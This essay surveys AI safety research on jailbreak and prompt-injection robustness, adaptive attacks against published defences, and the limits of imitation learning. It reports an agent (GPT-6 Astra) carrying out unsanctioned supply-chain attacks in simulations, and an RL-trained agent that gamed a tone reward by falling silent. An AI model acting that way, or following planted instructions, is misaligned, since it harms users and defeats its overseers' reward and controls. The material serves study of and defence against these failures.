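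OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts how often GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed content. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with an older model, GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. For every 100,000 turns, it forecast that about 8.6 would break its harassment policy, 70 would contain disallowed sexual content, and 20 would contain disallowed responses on mental health. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with real use, the typical error was a factor of 1.2.

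A model that is dependable in ordinary use can still be easy to misuse. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests. These tests cover a different kind of harm from the forecasts, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a 41% failure rate is far higher than a few in 10,000.

Average-case reliability is still a demanding standard. At 8.6 violations per 100,000 turns, a billion turns would contain 86,000. Failures can also be concentrated in a small group without raising the average much. If all the bad mental-health replies went to people in distress, who accounted for 1% of turns, an overall rate of 0.02% would mean one bad reply in every 50 they received. Developers therefore have to measure the average separately for the people whom failures would harm most. OpenAI does some of this, using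 test conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger.

### Agents that choose what they read

In OpenAI's forecast, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote only the last reply in each conversation, after GPT-5.5 had written the earlier ones. The forecast therefore covers situations that GPT-5.5 and its users had got into, but misses any that GPT-5.6 Sol would create itself, a limitation that matters more for agents.

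An agent determines many of its own inputs, because it chooses which pages to open and which commands to run, then reads the results along with its own earlier text. If its choices make no input more than $k$ times as likely as in typical use, its failure rate is at most $k$ times the typical rate, by the same reasoning as for a quantilizer. For example, if $k$ is 1,000, a model that fails on one typical input in a million fails on at most one in a thousand of the agent's inputs. Nobody knows $k$ for a real agent, and attackers try to increase it by planting instructions where agents will look.

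The agent's own judgment can further increase the chance that an attack succeeds. For example, an agent might find 20 pages about a software error, one of which contains planted instructions. If it picked a page at random, it would follow the planted one 5% of the time. If it instead picks the page it rates as offering the quickest solution, an attacker can write the planted page to earn an inflated rating, and the agent may follow it nearly every time.

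Even without an attacker, a small chance of a mistake at each step adds up over a long task, just as a small chance of success adds up over an attacker's repeated attempts. A mistake also stays in the agent's context, so it can affect every later step unless the agent corrects it.

The defence of the 2023 view holds up well for chatbots but less well for agents. Step 5 may still be true of an agent hit by prompt injection, since an outsider wrote the hostile text. But the victim can be a user who attacked nobody and couldn't have known what the agent would read. The 2023 answer is to trust a model only while nobody feeds it adversarial inputs, and such a user can't guarantee that. Agents can also do harm with no attacker involved. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found GPT-6 Astra carrying out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations.

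### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested how well 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections withstand a determined attacker. Most of the original papers reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but their tests usually used a fixed list of known attacks or an automatic attack that didn't take the defence into account.

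The new tests used attackers that adapted to each defence and had plenty of computing power. The automated attackers ran a loop that proposed inputs, scored the results and used the scores to produce better inputs. This is the search that step 2 describes, but the attacker runs it outside the model. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack competition.

| Type of defence | Examples | Success of the adaptive attack |
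|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95%, compared with as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
| Training on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96%, compared with 2% for fixed attacks |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| A separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
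| A hidden check that the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

The fixed lists measured something close to average-case robustness over a distribution of old attacks. A defence could pass that test with almost no worst-case robustness. Training on known attacks failed much as training KataGo on known ring positions did.

People were still better attackers than programs. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. This comparison favours the humans, because a success by any one of several hundred people counted.

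Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they ignored how many resources an attack needed. Their success rates therefore don't predict how often attacks succeed in daily use. They also tested each defence in its own setting, so a defence with a 71% attack success rate isn't necessarily better than one with 95%. They concede that detectors are worth having against unskilled attackers, although stacking several of them didn't stop the adaptive attacks.

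### How much effort it takes to break a current model

The best evidence on commercial systems comes from testers who work with the developers. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. The forbidden information they obtained with these jailbreaks was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model would give without safeguards.

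The effort required to break safeguards had risen sharply in some areas. The institute compared two models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the older model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, and the attack then worked on 98% of requests. Breaking the newer model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack, which worked on 89%. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

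This progress is uneven. Xander Davies, who works at the institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Davies also reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Scores on capability tests explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (an $R^2$ of 0.097). Davies attributes the gains to developers' work on defences, so buyers can't assume that a smarter model is safer. FAR.AI similarly estimated that the amount an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak with its automated toolkit varied more than a hundredfold between models.

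Attacks still succeed against systems released in 2026. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over many turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of the system card. Some took only hours to find, though the testers had much more access than ordinary users.

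GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is more robust by OpenAI's own measurements. It refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests on which GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 59%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to an automated attacker's planted instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79% of queries. OpenAI had trained Astra with automated attackers, but to check whether the resistance carries over to new attacks, it took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker it had kept out of training.

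Whether 99.79% is high enough depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If attempts were independent and each was as likely to succeed as the average attempt in the test, an attacker would need about 330 for an even chance of success, up from 18 at the earlier rate. After 1,000 attempts the chance would be 88%. This is a large improvement but still far from worst-case robustness. For jailbreaks over several turns, OpenAI now uses a measure closer to what an attacker cares about, in which the model passes at $n$ attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

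The tests of Astra's resistance to jailbreaks measure the robustness of the model alone. They leave out the classifiers and other safeguards in the public product, which make attacks considerably harder. The institute's testers usually attack the whole system.

### What developers require of themselves

No developer can promise that a model will refuse harmful requests on every input, and OpenAI's rules don't require it. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI grades models by how much severe harm their abilities could do. It treated GPT-5.6 as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, so it gave the model safeguards meant to "sufficiently minimize" those risks. Because the standard applies to severe harm, a jailbreak that doesn't lead to severe harm doesn't violate it.

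OpenAI argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and that safeguards can break the chain at any point. Suppose an attacker needs five pieces of forbidden help and has a 30% chance of getting each. If those chances are independent, the attacker gets all five about 0.2% of the time. But a universal jailbreak works for every step, so the chances are no longer independent. An attacker with a 30% chance of finding one has a 30% chance of completing the chain. This is why developers and testers put so much work into finding universal jailbreaks before attackers do.

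The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that combining different safeguards, or defence in depth, has become the usual approach, and that prompt injections have become less successful over time. GPT-5.6's safeguards include refusals by the model itself, classifiers that monitor its internal activations and can stop an answer midway, and systems that check for suspicious patterns across conversations.

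Watching accounts changes the arithmetic of repeated attempts. Let each attempt succeed with probability $p$, and let the developer catch and ban the attacker with probability $d$ after each failure. The chance of success before a ban is

$$\frac{p}{p + d - pd}.$$

For $p$ = 1 in 10,000 and $d$ = 1 in 100, this is about 1%, no matter how many times the attacker tries. An attacker who can open 100 accounts is back to a 63% chance. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. In effect, the company estimates who is choosing the inputs and sets the standard to match. These measures don't work for a model that attackers run on their own computers.

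Safeguards against adversarial users also hinder other users. A model that refused every request would be perfectly robust against jailbreaks, but it would be useless. OpenAI's cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and the company admits that they get in the way of harmless users.

In practice, developers aim for robustness against attackers with limited time, money and accounts. This fits the definition of worst-case robustness, which covers only inputs within an adversary's reach. A safeguard that increases the time needed for an attack from 10 minutes to seven hours puts some inputs out of reach for some people. It does much less against a government or criminal group that can assign staff to the attack.

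OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also requires safeguards for Astra even when it is used only within the company, because of its cyber abilities and its capacity to act on its own. OpenAI monitors every internal session in which Astra uses tools and alerts people who can stop it. The company evidently does not trust a model trained with rewards just because its users aren't hostile.

### Whether more reasoning helps

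A model that has time to think might notice that a request is a trick. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (January 2025), using two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how much the models reasoned before answering and how much effort the attacker put in. They did not train the models against the attacks or warn them.

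Many of the tasks had deliberately clear rules. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text, which the attacker controlled and used to try to get a particular wrong answer, such as 42. In another, the model looked up a fact on a web page that contained planted instructions to output a certain word. For a given amount of attacker effort, attacks generally succeeded less often as the models reasoned more, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. In some cases the success rate rose at first, apparently because a model that barely reasons can't work out what the attacker wants.

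More reasoning did not help when the rules were vague. Zaremba and colleagues had another language model reword requests for harmful help, with up to 25 attempts and feedback after each failure. The attacking model usually succeeded within a few attempts, however much the target reasoned. The researchers attribute this more to the scoring than to the target model. Once the attacker had removed any sign of bad intent, the remaining question often had legitimate uses, and answering it might not have broken OpenAI's policy.

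The researchers also had 40 people try to get o1-preview to break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level and tried them at the other levels.

| Measure | Least reasoning | Second level | Third level | Fourth level | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
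| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Increasing reasoning from the minimum to the maximum doubled the work needed to find an attack. That improvement is useful, but much smaller than the fortyfold increase the UK AI Security Institute measured between two models.

Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a way to make o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool. Developers can watch for unusually short reasoning. Attacks also succeeded more often when a model reasoned far longer than usual for the task. The researchers suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops and that an attacker could cause this on purpose. Alternatively, difficult cases might cause both the longer reasoning and the additional failures.

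Later results show that stronger attackers can still succeed against models that reason, much as attackers kept beating KataGo when it searched ten million positions per move. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Google's Model Armor detector combined with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 also reason before they answer, and both had universal jailbreaks. None of these tests varied the amount of reasoning, so they don't contradict the trend that Zaremba and colleagues found.

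An agent that reasons for longer may also take more actions. The January 2025 experiments scored only the final answer, so a model that nearly followed an attack but corrected itself before answering counted as safe. An agent that opens files and sends messages while it reasons can do harm before it corrects itself.

According to Zaremba and colleagues, a model can respond safely to an attack only if four conditions hold. It must tell the parts of its input apart, there must be a clear specification of what it may do, that specification must be available to it, and it must apply the specification correctly to unfamiliar cases. More reasoning helps with the last condition. It should therefore help more against planted instructions than against requests for dangerous help, because the rule against following instructions in a web page is clearer than any line between chemistry teaching and weapons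 advice. The experiments fit this prediction: more reasoning reduced the success rate of planted instructions to zero in most settings but made little difference to reworded requests for harmful help. However, an injection can redefine the terms of the user's task instead of giving an order, as one found by Nasr and colleagues' attacker did, and a model that reasons carefully from the wrong definitions will still do the wrong task.

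## Models trained only to imitate people

According to the second half of step 6, people can trust an imitation-only model as long as nobody attacks it. The answerer's example was Gato, which they took to be trained only to predict human actions. They therefore expected it to struggle with new tasks and not exceed human ability.

### What Gato learned from

Gato is a transformer that uses the same 1.2 billion parameters to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) describe turning words, image patches, button presses and joint movements into tokens, then training the network with the usual next-token loss. The loss counted only text and recorded actions, so Gato never had to predict what it would see next. To play a game, Gato receives part of a successful demonstration and the current screen, then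 produces an action.

The forum's description fits only a small part of Gato's training data, most of which came from other programs. Text and captioned images, which come from people, made up 14.7% of the average training batch. The other 85.3% consisted of recordings from 596 control tasks. For these, Reed and colleagues mostly trained specialist agents by reinforcement learning and recorded them while they learned. For a set of instruction-following puzzles, they used a scripted bot with access to information the player doesn't normally have.

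Reed and colleagues also found that it helped to keep only episodes that scored at least 80% of what the specialist could sustain. Gato's loss contains no reward, but this filter uses reward to decide what Gato imitates. If a specialist had found a bug that gave it a high score, episodes in which it exploited the bug would have passed the filter, and Gato would have learned to do the same. Reed and colleagues don't report any such case, but an imitator can inherit the effects of a flawed reward without being trained on that reward.

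Gato reached at least half the specialist's score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human on 23 of 51 Atari games, though the specialists generally outperformed it. The researchers kept four tasks out of training to test how well it adapted to new ones. A demonstration in the prompt made little difference, partly because Gato's context holds only 1,024 tokens. They therefore had to train it further on each new task, and on one of them, a boxing game, the earlier training didn't help at all. These results support the answerer's doubts about new tasks, at least for a small model with a short context.

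How good an imitator can get depends on its demonstrators. Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human on 44 of the 51 games. On the other seven, the specialists that supplied its data had played worse than the average human.

A model that learns only from people can do better than each of them by removing their random errors. Suppose many chess players each find the best move in a position 60% of the time and play each of four bad moves 10% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies and always plays the most likely move will find the best one every time. This fails when most players make the same mistake, because that mistake is then the most likely move.

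### Five assumptions behind the trust

The absence of attackers is the only condition that the 2023 answer names, but its conclusion rests on five assumptions:

- The people it imitates behave well.
- It meets situations like those in its data.
- Learning to imitate gives it no goals of its own.
- Nobody supplies adversarial inputs.
- Nobody adds a reward or a search after training.

Ordinary internet text doesn't satisfy the assumption about good behaviour. Reed and colleagues warn that Gato's text and image data contain racist and sexist material, and they filtered out only sexually explicit content. An accurate imitator reproduces bad behaviour about as often as it appears in similar contexts in its training data. If one in 200 customer-service replies in the data is abusive, about one in 200 of the model's replies will be too. This happens without an attacker or search, and nothing pushes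 the rate above one in 200. Developers can lower the rate by choosing the data more carefully.

People's good behaviour also depends on their circumstances. The people in the training data have ordinary human powers, and almost none of them could run a thousand copies of themselves or read every email in a company. A model that can do such things has few examples of how to behave in its situation, however decent the people in its data are.

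### How small errors compound

Behavioural cloning is the use of supervised learning to train a policy to reproduce recorded actions. A known weakness of the method is that the policy's actions affect its later inputs, so one mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstrator encountered, and the data contain no examples of how to recover from it.

Ross and Bagnell calculated in 2010 how much damage this can do, a result that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) summarise in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, and the model makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in situations that the demonstrator also reaches. The chance that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$. In the worst case, it never finds its way back and gets every later step wrong. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

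$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\varepsilon = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\varepsilon.$$

The limit grows with the square of the task's length. For a model that makes a mistake on one step in a thousand, the numbers are:

| Steps in the task | Expected mistakes if it recovers at once | Expected mistakes if it never recovers | Limit $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
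| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Something similar can happen to a language model, because its output becomes part of its input. If it makes a careless error, the text so far looks like the work of a careless author, so more errors become the likely continuation. Reed and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a model treats an action it sampled as evidence about which task it is doing and then continues with the wrong task. They prompt Gato with a successful demonstration partly to prevent this.

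A model that has drifted off course like this is usually incompetent rather than malicious. For example, a robot arm that loses track of a block drops it. The 2023 claim was about misaligned goals, so compounding error doesn't refute it directly. But the reason to trust an imitator is that it does what decent people did, which no longer applies in situations those people never faced.

Later generalist agents had the same weakness. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) presents GEA, an agent in the spirit of Gato, and reports that it rarely handled mistakes well after its imitation stage. *OmniActor* (2025) notes that GEA's training also includes online reinforcement learning, which lets the agent learn from the results of its own actions. This is a natural remedy, but it means that GEA is no longer trained only by imitation.

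Other remedies still rely on imitation. Ross and Bagnell proposed a training procedure that lowers the limit to about $T\varepsilon$ in environments where recovery is possible. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) describes a method that trains several imitators and gives control to an expert when they disagree too much. Its tests used simulations of a pendulum and a running robot.

### Goals that come from the people imitated

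People make plans, so predicting what they will write can require working out what they want. Suppose a fraudster slowly wins a victim's confidence over a long exchange of emails. A model that represents the fraudster's aim will predict the eventual request for money better than one that represents only the fraudster's style, so training favours representing the aim. The experiments on look-ahead found language models representing words they were about to write, but didn't test for representations of an author's aim, which would be a much larger thing to represent.

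When a model learns to predict what a person will write, it represents the person's aim as a fact about them, like their age or dialect. It uses the same representation when it generates text, so if it imitates a fraudster, its messages will serve the fraudster's aim to the extent that the imitation is accurate. The context determines which author the model imitates, and a user can supply a harmful context without bad intentions. For example, a user who pastes in an angry argument and asks for the next reply will probably get an angry one.

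A model imitating a fraudster is still much less dangerous than a planner with wrong values. The model plots about as well as the fraudsters in its data, stops when the context changes, and doesn't look for contexts in which it could be a fraudster.

A more worrying possibility is that training produces a network with a goal of its own, which predicts text accurately only because that serves the goal. A low loss can't rule this out, since very different motives can lead to the same behaviour during training. But next-token training doesn't reward effects on the world, so it is unclear why such a goal would develop. The assumption that imitation introduces no goals is plausible for today's predictors, but nobody has shown that it holds in general.

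### How a prompt brings out a badly behaved author

An attacker can choose the context deliberately. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that in certain conditions this always works. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text,

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+,$$

where $P_-$ is badly behaved, $P_+$ is well behaved, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before the model has read anything. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1. The theorem makes three assumptions:

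- The weight $\alpha$ is greater than zero.
- Whatever the prompt, sentences from $P_-$ have an average score of at most $\gamma$, a negative number.
- The two sources remain distinguishable. After any number of sentences drawn from $P_-$, the next one is still more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, by more than $\beta$ on average in the logarithm of the probability.

Then for any small $\eta > 0$ there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \eta$, and the number of sentences it needs is

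$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\eta} + \ln 4\right).$$

The attacker only has to write sentences typical of the bad source. By Bayes' rule, each one makes it more likely that the text comes from $P_-$. Suppose the bad source starts with a probability $\alpha$ of one in a billion, and each sentence raises its log odds by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. Its probability is then 33% after four sentences and 99% after five. If bad behaviour were made a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need fewer than two extra sentences. The same is true if the best-behaved of 1,000 replies were picked.

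Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta. They couldn't extract a real bad source from the model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used its sentences as the prompt. The chat model started to behave badly after about three sentences, and an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The original model, before Meta trained it to behave well, was vulnerable too, but its estimated $\beta$ was about a fifth as large. This suggests that training with human feedback may make bad behaviour rarer but easier for a prompt to single out.

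The paper's abstract says that, within the limits of the framework, the result covers any behaviour that has some probability of occurring. Those limits exclude a rare slip that doesn't belong to any recognisable kind of text, because the attacker has no kind of text to imitate in the prompt. The framework also requires $P_-$ to stay bad whatever the prompt contains, whereas a real author who is cruel in one conversation may be kind in another. The theorem is most convincing for behaviour that goes with a distinct type of author, such as a bigot or a con artist.

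A model could still be deceived even if every bad author were removed from its training data. Suppose it perfectly imitates one honest and careful person. A skilled liar can deceive that person, and therefore the model. The liar also gets more chances with the model, because a fresh copy has no memory of the lies that failed.

A model that perfectly imitated a person would be as easy to persuade as that person. Step 6 sets attacks aside, which excludes a lot for such a model, because anything that could persuade the person to do harm counts as an attack.

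### Adding a reward to an imitator

When developers train an imitator further with rewards, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is supposed to keep it about as safe as the people it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt this.

Suppose a trusted person would never press a certain button. An imitator can't rule this out from limited data, so it gives pressing the button a probability of one in a million. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes presses the button. Training penalises an imitator heavily for ruling out things that people do, and only slightly for allowing things they never do.

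Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts a single-minded pursuit of reward. The two fit all data from before the event equally well, so if the variant's program is $\Delta$ bits longer, it keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.

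An agent trained with rewards can use this by behaving normally until the event and then pursuing reward almost perfectly. Its total divergence from the imitator over its whole life is at most about $\Delta$ bits. If $\Delta$ is 30, for example, the variant has about a billionth of the original's weight, and the agent needs a total allowance of 30 bits, or about 21 nats (the unit based on natural logarithms).

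More training data helps very little. As more things happen, the simplest event that has yet to happen takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The theorem suggests that the reference model will assign simple exploits a higher probability than people's actual behaviour would imply, so the penalty has to be stronger.

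Another experiment in the paper used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, to play a student. An agent that started from the same model played the teacher. The agent received a reward when a separate program judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. It could diverge by at most 10 or 20 nats per conversation, depending on the run.

With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Switching to silence used much of the allowance, but staying silent used almost none, because a language model assigns high probability to continuing a pattern. With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

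With an allowance of 10 nats, an agent can make an event certain if the imitator gives it a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who stays silent when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent had moved further from real people than from the imitator. Silence was no less common when conversations were longer and the total allowance stayed the same, so a small divergence per token is not much reassurance.

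The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent using up its allowance to reach a simple behaviour that people rarely show, but not that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple. The theorem also concerns an imitator that nobody could build. The assumption that nobody adds anything after training is still clearly essential, because an imitator that is harmless by itself can be a poor safeguard for a system that optimises.

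### Adding a search to an imitator

Search can make an imitator much more capable. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players make and break alliances, so an agent has to understand people as well as play strong moves. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a policy on human games, then searched for moves with a high estimated value while penalizing departures from the human policy. In the version of the game without negotiation, the resulting agent predicted human moves as accurately as imitation alone and played much better.

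Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) developed this into an agent called Diplodocus, which they describe in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players.

Diplodocus partly meets the 2023 answer's challenge to propose a design that could surpass people without needing robust values. It stays fairly close to human play and still beats strong players. But its advantage comes from searching for moves with high estimated values, so errors in those estimates matter again. The penalty for departing from human play limits how far the search can exploit these errors. Diplomacy's rules also limit the damage, because they restrict which moves are possible and determine the final score. An agent working in a company's computer systems has no such rules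 to restrict its actions or determine its score.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Imitation also has some of the strongest formal safety results in the field. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that learns while it acts and returns control to the demonstrator when it is uncertain. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. The remaining probability is the chance that it returns control.

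Suppose three plausible models of a driver give braking probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and accelerating probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, so it brakes with probability 0.7, accelerates with probability 0.1, and asks the driver with the remaining probability of 0.2. If one of the three models is correct, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the driver would, so it never takes one that the driver would never take.

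Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that an imitator's requests for help become rarer over time, and that events that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in control remain unlikely with the imitator in control. Unlike earlier theory, their results don't require the environment to reset after a mistake. In a simulated travel agency, the imitator recommended restaurants to three clients who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, on roughly 4% of recommendations, and no client left.

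The proven limit is far weaker than this result. With the settings from the travel agency and equal initial weight on every model, the limit can rule out an event only if the demonstrator's own probability of causing it is below about $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$, so in practice the guarantee is useful only for things the demonstrator would never do.

The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. The true demonstrator has to be among the models that the imitator considers, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. The designers have to choose well how many models the imitator takes seriously. And the environment has to respond to an action in the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator takes it. These assumptions allow the environment to contain an attacker, but the guarantee is only relative to the demonstrator, so it doesn't rule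 out attacks that would probably have fooled the person too.

Cohen and colleagues propose using this cautious imitator as the reference model when training with rewards. Since the imitator never overestimates the probability of an action, a policy that stays close to it is at least as close to the real demonstrator. An agent could then search for reward and still avoid everything the demonstrator would never do. But the agent sometimes has to ask for help, and Cohen and colleagues expect it to reach only moderately superhuman performance. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model. An ensemble of models might approximate one, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on that where a mistake could be catastrophic.

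### How much of today's good behaviour comes from imitation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argued in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that imitation explains much of why language models behave as well as they do. Next-token training turns predictions directly into behaviour, so a model that predicts a helpful reply writes one. People, by contrast, generally copy others only when they want to. Someone who can predict a rude neighbour's next remark doesn't feel compelled to say it.

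On this view, language models are mostly decent because they copy mostly decent people, not because their developers have found a reward that produces decency. This doesn't reassure Byrnes about the future, because he expects more powerful AI to get its abilities from reinforcement learning and planning, which would not produce human decency.

The reward hacking that developers now report fits this view, since it appears when models learn from rewards. But a model trained only to imitate people is not a dependable assistant either. It will continue a cruel text as readily as a kind one, and developers use rewards partly to prevent that. Good behaviour may come from imitation and become more consistent with later training. To test this, researchers could train two models on the same amount of text, but remove most examples of people helping each other from one model's text. They would then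 give both models the same training with rewards. If Byrnes is right, the model that saw fewer of these examples should behave noticeably worse in situations that the rewards didn't cover.
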